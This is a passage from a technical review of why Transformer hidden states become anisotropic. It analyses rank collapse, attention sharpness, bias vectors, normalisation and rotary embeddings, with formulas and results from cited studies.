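When both positions attend equally to the whole sequence, $O=Y$ and the similarity is 1, even without any common part. Outputs from different sequences share no tokens, so the term with $O$ is zero. A stack of attention layers without MLPs or residual connections can therefore shrink each sequence to a single point while the points for different sequences remain unrelated.

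Contraction is slower in a decoder, where position $i$ can average only the first $i$ vectors. For long sequences of independent vectors, the average similarity within a sequence is 2/3 after one round of flat averaging, 8/9 after two and 0.94 after three. Li and colleagues give the approximation

$$1-\frac1{L^2}\Big(1-\frac1T\Big),$$

where $L$ counts the input as the first layer. For large $T$, it agrees with the values after two and three rounds, but after one round it gives 0.75 instead of 2/3. They conclude from the factor $1-1/T$ that short sequences contract more. In their derivation, though, this factor comes entirely from including each vector's similarity with itself, which has more weight when there are few vectors.

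### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

In rank collapse, the hidden states of a whole sequence contract towards one vector. The name comes from the fact that a matrix with identical rows has rank 1. *KiteNorm* (2026) follows Noci and colleagues (2022) in measuring rank collapse by the average similarity between the tokens of a sequence. In the opposite failure, entropy collapse, each position attends to only a few others, which are determined by the random initial weights. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) derives both failures from one theory of untrained attention.

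For a long sequence whose tokens have average similarity $\rho$, their formula for the similarity after one attention layer is

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)Y}.$$

This is the amplification formula from above, with $\rho$ as the common part's share of the squared length. What Giorlandino and Goldt add is a way to calculate $Y$ from the scale of the initial query and key weights. They noticed that a row of random attention scores has the same mathematics as the random energy model, a physical system whose states have random energies. Let the scores of normalised tokens have a standard deviation of $\beta\sqrt{\ln T}$. As $T$ grows, there is a sharp threshold at

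$$\beta_c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}}.$$

Below the threshold, attention spreads over so many positions that $Y$ goes to zero. Above it, $Y=1-\beta_c/\beta$, and a few positions keep a sizeable share of the weight however long the sequence is.

If the tokens start with a similarity of 0.3, the threshold is $\beta=1.69$. For any smaller $\beta$, one layer without a residual connection makes the tokens of an infinitely long sequence identical. At $\beta=4$, similarity rises only to 0.43, but $Y$ is 0.58, about the value it would have if each position attended to fewer than two others. For 1,024 unrelated tokens, the threshold corresponds to a score standard deviation of about 3.7. The GPT-2-style models have a standard deviation of about 0.3, far below the threshold. Giorlandino and Goldt warn that in sequences of realistic length, the transition is gradual and starts at about half the threshold.

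Large initial weights are a poor way to avoid rank collapse, because training then starts from arbitrary attention patterns that are hard to unlearn. Giorlandino and Goldt recommend small query and key weights with strong residual connections. They trained 60-layer BERT-style models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Models that started in either failure region didn't learn.

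#### What limits rank collapse?

Residual connections make the largest difference. In a simulation with 32 tokens and six layers, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) found that the hidden states kept a rank of 32 with residual connections and fell to rank 1 without them.

The position of the normalisation determines how much attention can add to the running total. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, calculated the expected change in similarity within a sequence for an untrained decoder. For long sequences, their formula reduces to

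$$\Delta\rho\approx\frac{\kappa\,\rho(1-\rho)}{1+\kappa\rho},$$

where $\kappa$ measures the strength of the attention output relative to the running total. In a post-norm model, $\kappa$ is the same in every layer. With their initial weights it is 1/9, so a single attention layer raises similarity by at most about 0.026. In a pre-norm model, the running total grows with depth and $\kappa$ falls roughly in proportion to one over the layer number, so similarity grows more slowly.

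Wang and colleagues tested the cause directly by subtracting the uniform average over earlier positions from the attention weights of an untrained 48-layer Llama-style model. Most of the growth in similarity disappeared. The post-norm version of the model trained stably at a learning rate of 0.0006 but collapsed after about 2,600 steps at 0.0008. After collapsing, it did little better than a predictor that uses only each token's overall frequency. *Force without transmission* (2026) shows that pre-norm models can also collapse, by deliberately inducing collapse in small pre-norm decoders with 12 and 24 layers.

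Restricting which positions can attend to one another slows the collapse but doesn't stop it. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that without normalisation or residual connections, hidden states still collapse exponentially under a causal mask or a sliding window, because over enough layers all tokens can receive information from some shared token. With a narrower window, that information takes more layers to reach every token.

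Layer normalisation can prevent collapse for some value matrices but not for others. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, adding it to untrained attention layers kept the tokens' distance from their mean well above zero. Without it the distance fell, but part of that fall may come from shrinking vectors, because they didn't divide the distance by the vectors' length.

Giorlandino and Goldt also studied a more targeted change, which subtracts the sequence's average value vector from the attention output. In their theory, this prevents rank collapse under both placements of the normalisation. In early experiments, 30-layer models with this change trained in settings where standard attention failed.

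Trained models can be strongly anisotropic without rank collapse. Wu and colleagues ran Wikipedia excerpts through BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. Each excerpt's hidden states kept essentially full rank, while the absolute cosine similarity between its tokens tended to rise with depth.

### Flat attention or sharp attention?

In the untrained models, flat attention makes hidden states alike, whereas Godey and colleagues connect anisotropy with sharp attention. If attention spreads evenly over 128 positions, a similarity of 0.32 between sequences rises to 0.98, but over four positions it rises only to 0.65, and with all the weight on one position it doesn't rise at all. Wu and colleagues likewise found that sharper attention slowed rank collapse at first, especially when every token could attend to every other. If training sharpens attention, it should weaken the amplification that Li and colleagues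 describe.

The two accounts can still both be right, because similarity could first arise under flat attention and then contribute to sharper attention during training. Li and colleagues describe flat attention as a cause of the similarity. In Godey and colleagues' account, sharp attention either results from a common component, such as a bias vector added by hand, or is the goal that training shifts the queries and keys towards.

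Sharp attention can also make tokens alike when every position attends to the same token. In that case $O=Y=1$, and all the outputs in the sequence are identical. If the shared token is a start marker that begins every text, as in many attention sinks, the outputs can also match across texts. Rank collapse and entropy collapse can therefore occur together, and *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) cites theoretical work that reaches the same conclusion. Whether sharp attention makes tokens more or less alike depends on where the weight goes as well as how concentrated it is.

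### The weaker effect in Llama-style models

Li and colleagues repeated the token-preference test with an untrained Llama-style model the same size as their small GPT-2. Across 10,000 random sequences, the most common output token came up only six to nine times, while chance alone would give a maximum of four or five. They describe the preference as consistent across architectures, but it is tens of times weaker in this model than in GPT-2. They don't explain the difference or report cosine similarities for the Llama-style model.

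The MLP is a likely reason. Llama uses a gated design called SwiGLU,

$$W_2\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1x)\odot W_3x\big),$$

where SiLU is an asymmetric function much like GELU. The second factor, $W_3x$, is as likely to be negative as positive, and for random weights it is independent of the first. The product therefore averages zero, and unrelated inputs don't acquire a common component. Wang and colleagues' formula for SwiGLU agrees with this. The MLP leaves the similarity of orthogonal tokens unchanged and slightly lowers that of tokens already alike, by about 0.011 at most.

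Attention would then have no common component to amplify in random inputs, but natural text may supply one. Texts share many frequent words, so some pairs of tokens from different texts have identical embeddings. If 1% of pairs match and all other embeddings are orthogonal, the average similarity is 0.01. Attention that weighted 1,024 tokens equally would raise it to 0.91, although residual connections would greatly reduce this effect. Li and colleagues chose tokens uniformly at random, which almost entirely excludes this source of similarity.

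A model's activation function doesn't predict whether it will be anisotropic after training. OPT uses ReLU and Qwen3 uses SwiGLU, yet Holmström and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.99 or more in some layers of both. If SwiGLU creates as little similarity as the formula implies, most of the similarity in Qwen3 must develop during training.

### Does the initial similarity survive training?

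Li and colleagues trained a model on web text and compared its checkpoints with the untrained original. They chose the 50 output coordinates with the highest average values before training. For each coordinate, they computed the correlation between the trained and untrained models' values on the same 10,000 random sequences. The correlations were small but tended to be higher than those with a model trained from a different seed.

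This result shows that a trained model's responses to different inputs retain a faint trace of its initial weights. It doesn't show that the common component survives, because a correlation across inputs ignores the mean of each coordinate, and the common component consists of those means. To test whether the common component persists, we would need to compare the direction of the average hidden state before and after training.

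The untrained GPT-2-style model reached a similarity of 0.46, and Ethayarajh found roughly 0.6 in the middle layers of the trained GPT-2. We also can't tell from these values alone whether training enlarged the initial component or replaced it with another.

Li and colleagues also used the trace to identify models that descend from the same initialisation. Their test linked Llama-2-7B to CodeLlama-7B, even after another 500 billion tokens of training. Much of this work used Llama-style models, whose initial token preference was barely above chance. The random seed can therefore leave a detectable trace even when hidden states aren't strongly aligned at the start.

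## What does a common bias vector do to an untrained attention layer?

An untrained network can give its hidden states a common component, mainly through its MLPs. To study how such a component affects attention, Godey and colleagues added one fixed vector to every input of an untrained BERT layer, and attention became sharper. With random weights, this happens only if the vector increases the norm of the inputs to attention. If a normalisation layer comes between the vector and the attention sublayer, as in most current language models, the vector tends to flatten attention.

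### The experiment

Godey and colleagues took an embedding table and a single Transformer layer, both with BERT's random initial weights, and drew 16 sequences of 512 embeddings from the table. They then drew a random direction, scaled it to length $N$, and added this bias vector to every embedding. They repeated this with increasing $N$ to imitate the drift that Biś and colleagues had described. Because the layer doesn't produce the drift itself, the experiment can show the effects of a common component but not its origin.

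At every value of $N$, the outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs. We would expect a small increase from BERT's initial weights. As long as attention is nearly flat, it adds about 9% to the squared length of the common part and almost nothing to the individual parts. Including the MLP, we calculate that one layer raises an average cosine of 0.50 to about 0.52, and an average of 0.90 to about 0.91. Over many layers, these increases can add up to rank collapse. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) shows that dropout, which zeroes random coordinates during training, can prevent this collapse.

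Queries and keys grew longer as $N$ increased. They were anisotropic even at $N=0$, which Godey and colleagues tentatively attribute to BERT's initialisation. Independent embeddings should produce unrelated queries if the bias parameter $b_Q$ starts at zero, as it usually does in BERT. Starting $b_Q$ at random values instead could explain the result.

The attention scores moved away from zero. They fell in the run that Godey and colleagues plot but rose with other random weights and bias directions.

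To measure sharpness, they took the largest, median and smallest attention weight at each position and averaged each over the batch. As $N$ increased, the largest weights rose and the smallest fell. The trend was clearer in the largest and smallest weights over whole sequences. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, the 2023 version of the work, calls these attention patterns "categorical", while the 2024 version calls them sharp.

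Godey and colleagues caution that the effect is small at low $N$, and that the results "only hint" that drift helps attention become sharp.

### Half of the expansion cancels

To see how a common component can change attention, write each query and key as a mean plus a deviation, $q_i=\bar q+\tilde q_i$ and $k_j=\bar k+\tilde k_j$. The attention score then has four terms:

$$\sqrt{d_k}\,s_{ij}=\bar q\cdot\bar k+\tilde q_i\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot\tilde k_j+\tilde q_i\cdot\tilde k_j .$$

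The softmax normalizes the scores of different keys $j$ for one query $i$. The first two terms don't depend on $j$, so they add the same constant to every score in the row and cancel. The mean key therefore has no effect on attention. The mean query does affect it through the third term, $\bar q\cdot\tilde k_j$, which raises or lowers the score of position $j$ by the same amount for every query. The last term is the ordinary comparison of one token's query with another token's key.

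Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, confirmed this asymmetry in trained models. They replaced the key bias $b_K$ or the query bias $b_Q$ in every attention layer with random numbers between −5 and 5. Changing $b_K$ altered the final hidden states of RoBERTa-base by at most 0.0001 in any coordinate, which they attribute to rounding. Changing $b_Q$ altered some coordinates by more than 10. In three classifiers based on RoBERTa-large, accuracy changed as follows:

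| Task | Original | Random key bias | Random query bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 70.1% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 41.0% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 64.3% |

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) also derives the redundancy of key biases and concludes that attention layers never need them.

Engineers use the same cancellation to speed up attention. *SageAttention* (2024) subtracts the mean key before rounding the keys to 8-bit integers. The subtraction leaves the attention weights unchanged in exact arithmetic, and the smaller numbers lose less precision in rounding. *SageAttention2* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also subtracts a mean from each block of queries, which lets it use 4-bit integers. It drops the two terms that cancel but has to compute $\bar q\cdot\tilde k_j$ separately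 and add it back.

A common component $\bar x$ in the inputs contributes $W_Q\bar x$ to the mean query, as a query bias would. A model without bias parameters can therefore still favour certain positions for every query. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves a related result for attention without normalisation. A constant direction in the input can also supply whatever query and key biases contribute beyond the terms that cancel.

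The expansion also explains why the scores in Godey and colleagues' experiment could move either way. If the bias vector $b$ is long, a typical score is dominated by

$$\frac{\bar q\cdot\bar k}{\sqrt{d_k}}\approx\frac{(W_Qb)\cdot(W_Kb)}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

which is equally likely to be positive or negative when the weights are random. This is one of the terms that cancel, so the movement of the scores away from zero is not evidence of sharper attention. The changes in the largest and smallest attention weights are.

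### Longer queries sharpen attention

Attention sharpens when the scores within a row spread further apart. For random weights, we can calculate the spread with a few assumptions. Let the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be independent, with mean zero and variance $\omega^2$, and leave out the bias parameters. Averaged over the random weights, the squared difference between two scores in a row is

$$\mathbb E\big[(s_{ij}-s_{il})^2\big]=\omega^4\,\lVert x_i\rVert^2\,\lVert x_j-x_l\rVert^2 .$$

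Adding $b$ to every input leaves $x_j-x_l$ unchanged but usually makes $x_i$ longer. A longer input produces a longer query, which increases the effect of differences between the keys on the attention scores. This follows from the covariance of attention scores that Giorlandino and Goldt derive.

Now suppose that each embedding has length $s$ and an independent random direction. After the bias vector is added, $\lVert x_i\rVert^2\approx N^2+s^2$ and $\lVert x_j-x_l\rVert^2\approx2s^2$, so the variance of the scores in a row is

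$$V_{\text{raw}}\approx\omega^4 s^2(N^2+s^2).$$

This formula also explains why the effect is small at low $N$. The standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+N^2/s^2}$, which is 1.12 when the bias vector is half as long as an embedding and 1.41 when they are equally long. The standard deviation grows in proportion to $N$ only when the bias vector is much longer than the embeddings.

For 512 positions, Giorlandino and Goldt's threshold for concentrated attention corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 in the attention scores, and they expect the transition to begin at about half that. BERT normalises its embeddings to a length of about 27.7 before its first layer, and its initial weights ($\omega=0.02$) give the scores a standard deviation of 0.31. For the transition to begin, the bias vector would need to be nearly six times as long as an embedding. At that length, the average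 cosine between inputs would be 0.97.

The required $N$ depends heavily on whether the embeddings are normalised. Vectors taken straight from BERT's initial table are only about 0.55 long, so $N$ would have to reach about 8,000 for the same spread. Godey and colleagues say they drew the inputs from the table but don't mention normalising them, so it is hard to translate their bias lengths into effects on a complete BERT model.

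Large initial query and key weights also produce sharp attention, even without a common component, by magnifying the content term $\tilde q_i\cdot\tilde k_j$.

### Every query favours the same positions

The variance $V_{\text{raw}}$ has two parts. The mean query contributes $\omega^4N^2s^2$ and the content term $\omega^4s^4$, so the mean query's share is

$$\frac{N^2}{N^2+s^2}\approx\bar c,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cosine similarity of the inputs. At an average cosine of 0.90, about 90% of the variance in a row comes from preferences that all queries share. The bias vector makes attention sharper, but it also makes different tokens attend to much the same positions.

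Tokens that attend to the same positions get similar outputs, so the shared preferences could increase similarity within a sequence. Giorlandino and Goldt treat the overlap between different tokens' attention patterns as negligible for infinitely long sequences. But two rows of 512 scores with a correlation of 0.90 will often have their largest value at the same position.

Trained vision Transformers show a similar pattern. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) plots the attention weights of DeiT-S with a row for each query and a column for each key. The plots for the deeper layers contain vertical lines, which means that many queries attended to the same tokens.

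They then gave each attention head a learned score $w\cdot x_j$ for every token, which the head adds to that token's attention score for all queries. With further training, the learned scores came to approximate each token's average attention score, more closely in deeper layers. Ordinary attention already has a term of this form. The average score of token $j$, taken over all queries, is $\bar q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, which is the mean-query term plus a constant.

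This supports the idea that shared preferences matter in trained models. But the common part of the queries in these models could come from learned weights or a query bias, so drift in the hidden states may not have produced the vertical lines.

### Normalisation reverses the effect

In a pre-norm layer, attention receives a normalised copy of the hidden states. If the learned scale is 1 and the shift is 0, every vector in that copy has a squared length of $d$, so the queries can't grow longer with $N$. Normalisation also divides the differences between tokens by the greater length of the input. With $\lVert x_i\rVert^2=d$ and $\lVert x_j-x_l\rVert^2\approx2d(1-\bar c)$, the same calculation gives

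$$V_{\text{pre}}\approx\omega^4d^2(1-\bar c).$$

The variance now falls as the inputs become more alike. For embeddings that start at length 27.7 and BERT's initial weights, the standard deviations are:

| Bias length / embedding length | Average cosine of inputs | Score spread without normalisation | Score spread with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
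| 3 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 3.09 | 0.03 |

In the last row, without normalisation, a position whose score is one standard deviation above average gets about 22 times the weight of an average position, but with normalisation it gets only 1.03 times as much.

Giorlandino and Goldt's threshold for sharp attention implies the same contrast. Before they specialise to normalised inputs, the threshold for the weight scale $\beta$ is

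$$\beta_c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{q(q-p)}},$$

where $q$ is the average squared length of a token divided by $d$, and $p$ is the average dot product between tokens divided by $d$. A common bias vector raises $q$ and leaves $q-p$ unchanged, so the threshold falls and attention sharpens more easily. After normalisation, $q=1$ and $p=\bar c$, and the threshold rises with similarity. An appendix to the paper says that the pre-norm threshold also depends on $q$, but the authors' pre-norm algorithm normalises the inputs first and so removes that dependence.

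Godey and colleagues' results agree with the formula for inputs without normalisation. For normalised inputs, Giorlandino and Goldt simulated one attention layer with 1,024 tokens and found qualitative agreement with the predicted pattern, with deviations they attribute to the simulation's finite size. Neither group added a bias vector before a normalisation. The most direct test would be to repeat Godey and colleagues' experiment with a pre-norm layer and compare the spread of the scores with the table above.

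#### What about post-norm models?

Although BERT is a post-norm model, each attention sublayer in the complete model receives the output of an earlier normalisation, so its inputs also have a fixed length before training. If the common part of these inputs grows, the individual part has to shrink, and the pre-norm formula applies. BERT's post-norm design therefore doesn't imply that drift sharpens its attention at initialisation. Giorlandino and Goldt make the same point about BERT-style models. Similarity rises with depth, so the threshold for sharp attention is lowest in the first layer.

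Godey and colleagues added their vector directly to the layer's inputs, with no normalisation between it and the attention sublayer. In a trained pre-norm model, the learned shift $\beta$ of a layer normalisation can sharpen attention in the same way, because the shift is added after the rescaling. Most recent models use RMSNorm without a shift, so a common component in their running total is normalised before it reaches the attention sublayer. Training could still sharpen attention by changing the query and key weights, which the formulas here treat as random.

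#### Rotated queries and keys

Many current models, including Llama, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position. After rotation, a shared key vector points in a different direction at each position. The term $\bar q\cdot\bar k$ then depends on the distance between the two tokens and no longer cancels.

With random weights, the variance in a pre-norm layer becomes

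$$V_{\text{rotary}}\approx\omega^4d^2(1-\kappa\bar c),$$

where $\kappa$ is the cosine of the rotation angle between two positions, averaged over pairs of positions and over the different rotation speeds. For 512 positions and the rotation speeds of the original Llama, we estimate $\kappa$ at about 0.4. Even if all the inputs were identical, the variance would keep about 60% of its original value. A common component would therefore flatten attention much less than in the table, and the remaining preferences would depend increasingly on distance instead of content.

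### The fixed point in norm

Godey and colleagues also report a fixed point, a bias length $N^*$ at which the layer's inputs and outputs have the same average norm:

$$\mathbb E\lVert x+b\rVert=\mathbb E\lVert T(x+b)\rVert .$$

Here $T$ is the whole Transformer layer. They found that $N^*$ is of the same order of magnitude as the average norms of a trained BERT's hidden states, and took this as a hint that the representations stabilise near that norm. They left a closer analysis to future work.

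BERT's final normalisation explains the fixed point more simply. At initialisation, the normalisation's scale is 1 and its shift is 0, so every output has a norm of $\sqrt{768}\approx27.7$, whatever the attention sublayer and the MLP do. The fixed point $N^*$ is the bias length at which the inputs also have an average norm of 27.7. $N^*$ is therefore about 27.7 for embeddings straight from the initial table, but would be zero for embeddings already normalised to that length.

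The paper describes the plotted quantity in two ways. The account of the setup gives it as the average norm of the outputs, whereas the results refer to the norm of the average output and say that it rises with $N$. If the layer ends in BERT's usual normalisation, the average norm can't rise, so the rising curve must be the norm of the average output. Since all outputs have the same length, that quantity is

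$$\lVert\mathbb E\,T(x+b)\rVert\approx27.7\sqrt{\bar c_{\text{out}}},$$

where $\bar c_{\text{out}}$ is the average cosine of the outputs. The curve thus contains the same information as the output similarity, and it can't rise above 27.7. The equation for the fixed point compares average norms, so it doesn't describe this curve.

The match with trained BERT is also weak evidence for stabilisation. A trained BERT's hidden states are the output of a normalisation too, so the learned scale and shift roughly determine their length. If the scales stay near 1 and the shift is small, the norms will be around 27.7 whether or not the hidden states have a common component.

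In a pre-norm layer with random weights, we would expect no fixed point of this kind, because the running total keeps growing with depth.

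## Does training sharpen attention by shifting queries and keys?

During BERT's training, attention gets sharper while the average query and the average key in each head drift away from the origin. Godey and colleagues suggest that the need for sharp attention causes this drift, and that the drift makes the hidden states anisotropic. But attention can be sharp without any drift, and the drift of BERT's keys looks more like a result of anisotropic hidden states than a cause of them.

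### The MultiBERT checkpoints

Adding a bias vector to an untrained layer can't show what training does. Godey and colleagues therefore turned to the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models that Sellam and colleagues trained from different random seeds and released with intermediate checkpoints. They ran 128 samples from WikiText-103 through the checkpoints of seed 0 and averaged each head's queries and keys over all tokens. Three quantities changed over training:

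- The cosine between the mean query $\bar q$ and the mean key $\bar k$ moved away from zero in almost all heads. It tended to become positive in the first layers and negative in the last ones.
- The dot product $\bar q\cdot\bar k$ grew in magnitude.
- The entropy of the attention weights, $-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$, fell overall in every layer. Entropy is zero when one position gets all the weight and $\log T$ when $T$ positions share it equally. The first layers stayed sharper than the last.

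In 64 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.125, so chance is unlikely to explain strong alignment in so many heads.

To plot the drift, they projected queries and keys onto the main directions of both sets combined. Such a projection could exaggerate a direction that happens to separate queries from keys, so they repeated it with the main directions of the queries alone and of the keys alone, and the drift remained. The other MultiBERT seeds gave similar cosines, but this check is coarser because it joins the vectors of all heads before computing the cosine, so heads with aligned means can offset heads with opposed ones.

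In one example head, the query and key means began to move in the same direction within the first few steps, while in another they began to move apart only after 8% of training. The paper reports entropy as an average per layer, so we can't tell whether the second head's attention was already sharp by then.

### Does sharp attention need drift?

Godey and colleagues argue that training favours sharp attention, and that queries and keys drift along a shared axis, which makes their dot products large and so allows sharp patterns. In their account, this drift then distorts the hidden states. They add that Transformers for speech and images may also need sharp attention, which would explain why many of them are anisotropic. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they haven't proved that sharp attention requires anisotropic queries and keys.

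Attention can be sharp without shifted queries and keys. Suppose that each of 512 tokens has a query and a key of length 10 that both point in the token's own random direction. In a 64-dimensional head, a token's score with itself is $100/8=12.5$, while its other scores are scattered around zero. The token typically gives itself about 99% of its attention, although the queries and keys are isotropic. Giorlandino and Goldt showed that large random weights can also make attention sharp without a common component. It is still an open question whether training sharpens attention by shifting queries and keys.

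The growing dot product of the mean query and mean key is weak evidence that training sharpens attention by shifting queries and keys. In BERT, this product cancels in the softmax, so its growth doesn't change the attention weights. The mean query can sharpen attention only by acting on differences between keys, and the MultiBERT study didn't measure that effect.

### Keys that don't share the drift

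Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025) measured this in decoder models in a follow-up, *Q-Filters*. They found that the queries of a head have a clearly non-zero mean along only one direction, $u$. The average score of key $k_j$ over many queries is therefore roughly proportional to $k_j\cdot u$. In most heads of Llama-3.2-1B, ranking the keys by this projection came close to ranking them by the attention they received. So the mean query helps select keys in trained models.

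In the vast majority of heads in trained decoders, queries and keys lie on opposite sides of the origin along $u$. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, measured the cosine between the mean query and the mean key in four layers of three models. It ranged from −0.58 to −0.73 in Llama 3.1 8B and from −0.61 to −0.72 in Ministral 3 8B. In Qwen3 8B, it was between −0.15 and 0.07.

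When the mean query and mean key point in opposite directions, a typical key gets a low score, so a key without the common component scores higher than the rest. Suppose the mean query has length 8 and 999 keys extend 10 units in the opposite direction. In a 64-dimensional head, each of those keys scores −10 for the mean query. A single key at the origin scores 0 and gets 96% of the attention. Park, Jones and colleagues observed a pattern like this in Llama 3.2 3B (*KeyDiff*, 2025). The keys least similar to the others tended to receive the most attention, whatever the query. These keys often include attention sinks, such as the first token of a text.

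This limits the cancellation argument. A shift that every key shares has no effect, but a shift that a few keys don't share can make attention very sharp. Attention still depends only on the differences between keys. If the 999 keys were at the origin and the exceptional key moved 10 units towards the queries, the weights would be the same, but the mean key would be 0.01 units long instead of 9.99. A need for sharp attention therefore explains why some keys differ from the rest, but not why the majority drifted.

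A mathematical construction by Chen and colleagues shows how opposed means and sharp attention can coexist without one producing the other. They wanted to know how many keys a model must store to approximate attention when no query aligns closely with any key. For one range of cosines, their worst case uses, apart from padding that fixes the lengths,

$$k_i\propto\sqrt{\alpha}\,u_i+\sqrt{\beta}\,e_0,\qquad q_i\propto\sqrt{\alpha}\,u_i-\sqrt{\beta}\,e_0,$$

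where the $u_i$ are nearly orthogonal unit vectors and $e_0$ is a direction that all the vectors share. Matching pairs have cosine $\alpha-\beta$, and other pairs have a cosine close to $-\beta$. The shift along $e_0$ lowers both by the same amount, so it cancels in the softmax, and only $\alpha$ affects sharpness.

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.4$, the two cosines are 0.2 and −0.4. Queries and keys in models of this kind are often 15 to 20 units long in 128-dimensional heads, so this modest difference in cosine produces a score difference of 12 to 21. The construction concerns memory rather than training, but its queries and keys have opposed means, as in real models, and the shift that produces those means does not sharpen attention.

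### Where the mean query and the mean key come from

Even if a head benefits from a nonzero mean query, that mean needn't come from the hidden states. BERT's query bias $b_Q$ can produce it alone, and trained models rely on this bias, as Namazifar and colleagues showed for RoBERTa. Godey and colleagues didn't separate the hidden states' contribution, $W_Q\bar x$, from that of $b_Q$, although the MultiBERT checkpoints contain everything needed to do so.

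Keys are different, because the cancellation in the softmax also applies to their gradients. Adding a constant to all the scores in row $i$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradients of the loss with respect to those scores sum to zero. Therefore

$$\sum_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_i q_i\sum_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}=0 .$$

The left-hand side is also the gradient of the loss with respect to the key bias $b_K$. In BERT, this bias normally starts at zero, and the loss gradient does not move it, although the optimizer may amplify rounding errors. The mean key must then come almost entirely from $W_K\bar x$, which requires the hidden states to have a common component.

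For keys, it is therefore doubtful that cause and effect run in the direction the original argument claims. Within a sequence, the gradients that reach BERT's hidden states through the keys also sum to zero, so they can't directly push all the hidden states in the same direction, but gradients through the queries can. If the need for sharp attention creates anisotropy in BERT, we should expect it to act mainly through the queries, which the model could also shift using a bias parameter.

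Llama has no query or key biases, so its mean queries must come from a common component in the normalised hidden states. The opposed query and key means in Llama 3.1 8B therefore show that queries and keys can drift without bias parameters. But we can't infer the size of the common component from these means, because $W_Q$ can amplify it. If $W_Q$ stretched the common part about 4.4 times as much as the individual parts, hidden states with an average cosine of 0.50 could give queries with an average cosine of 0.95.

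If attention requires a nonzero mean query, removing the query bias $b_Q$ should make hidden states more anisotropic. A good test would compare two models that differ only in this bias. Comparing Qwen2 with Qwen3 is a poor test because they also differ in how they normalise queries and keys.

### Rotary models can use the product of the means

In models with rotary position embeddings, the product of the two means doesn't cancel. *TriAttention* (2026) writes the score of a typical query and key at distance $\Delta$ as

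$$s(\Delta)\propto\sum_f\lVert\bar q_f\rVert\,\lVert\bar k_f\rVert\cos(\omega_f\Delta+\phi_f),$$

where $f$ runs over pairs of coordinates, $\omega_f$ is the rotation speed of a pair, and $\phi_f$ is the angle between the two means in that pair before rotation. Some choices of means favour nearby tokens and others favour distant ones.

To test this formula, the researchers computed the means on separate calibration data and used them to predict how scores vary with distance in the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.5 in 54% of the heads and above 0.7 in 13%. The means therefore explain part of the pattern, but they explain half the variance or more in only about one head in eight. Correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the predicted differences, so these results don't measure how much the means sharpen attention.

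In rotary models, even drift shared by all keys can thus contribute to sharp attention. The gradients of the unrotated keys also no longer have to sum to zero, so training can move the mean key directly. Neither point helps explain the MultiBERT results, because BERT has no rotary embeddings.

### Query-key normalisation

Many recent models, including Qwen3 and OLMo 3, normalise each query and key before taking their dot product. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, explain what this removes by writing the score as

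$$s_{ij}=\frac{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert}{\sqrt{d_k}}\cos\theta_{ij}.$$

A longer query scales up all the scores in its row, which usually sharpens attention. A longer key increases the magnitude of one token's scores for every query. Normalisation nearly removes both effects, because its learned scale for each coordinate is the same for all tokens.

Query-key normalisation therefore prevents a common component from sharpening attention by lengthening the queries. It also makes drift in the keys counterproductive, because the typical distance between two keys of fixed length is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\bar c}$, where $\bar c$ is their average cosine. Raising $\bar c$ from 0.50 to 0.95 cuts this distance to about a third, which makes the keys harder to tell apart unless the learned scale grows to compensate.

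If models became anisotropic mainly because this lengthens their queries, query-key normalisation should greatly reduce anisotropy. It evidently hasn't in Qwen3, which uses this normalisation and has some of the highest average cosines Holmström and colleagues found. Within most heads, Qwen3-8B's queries also point in very similar directions before rotation. *TriAttention* reports that in 85% to 90% of the model's heads, the length of the mean query is more than 0.95 times the average query length.

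These results count against the explanation based on length. They don't rule out that attention needs a mean query, which can still favour certain keys or distances after normalisation. They are also consistent with the near-zero cosine between Qwen3's mean query and mean key, because Chen and colleagues measured the vectors after rotation, and averaging over many positions largely removes the coordinates that rotate quickly. Llama's means stay strongly opposed even after rotation, so the models do differ, but the comparison can't show that normalisation is the reason.

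Tao and colleagues compared the performance of models with standard attention, query-key normalisation and their own alternative, training them at sizes from 190 million to 7 billion parameters with the same data and random seeds at each size. In the 190-million-parameter models, they then swapped key lengths between sequences while keeping the key directions. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention but by only 0.0001 with normalisation, so the standard model had learned to use key length in a way the normalised model had not.

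The normalised models still performed about as well or better. At the smallest size, their validation loss was 4.10, against 4.19 for standard attention. At the largest, it was 2.90, against 2.89. *QUEST* (Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy task where normalisation does hurt. The lengths of the input vectors contain a clue, and models that normalised both queries and keys almost never solved the task. Language modelling seems to depend far less on such clues. Measuring the average cosine similarity between hidden states in Tao and colleagues' matched models would show directly whether normalisation affects anisotropy.

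### Changing the keys during training

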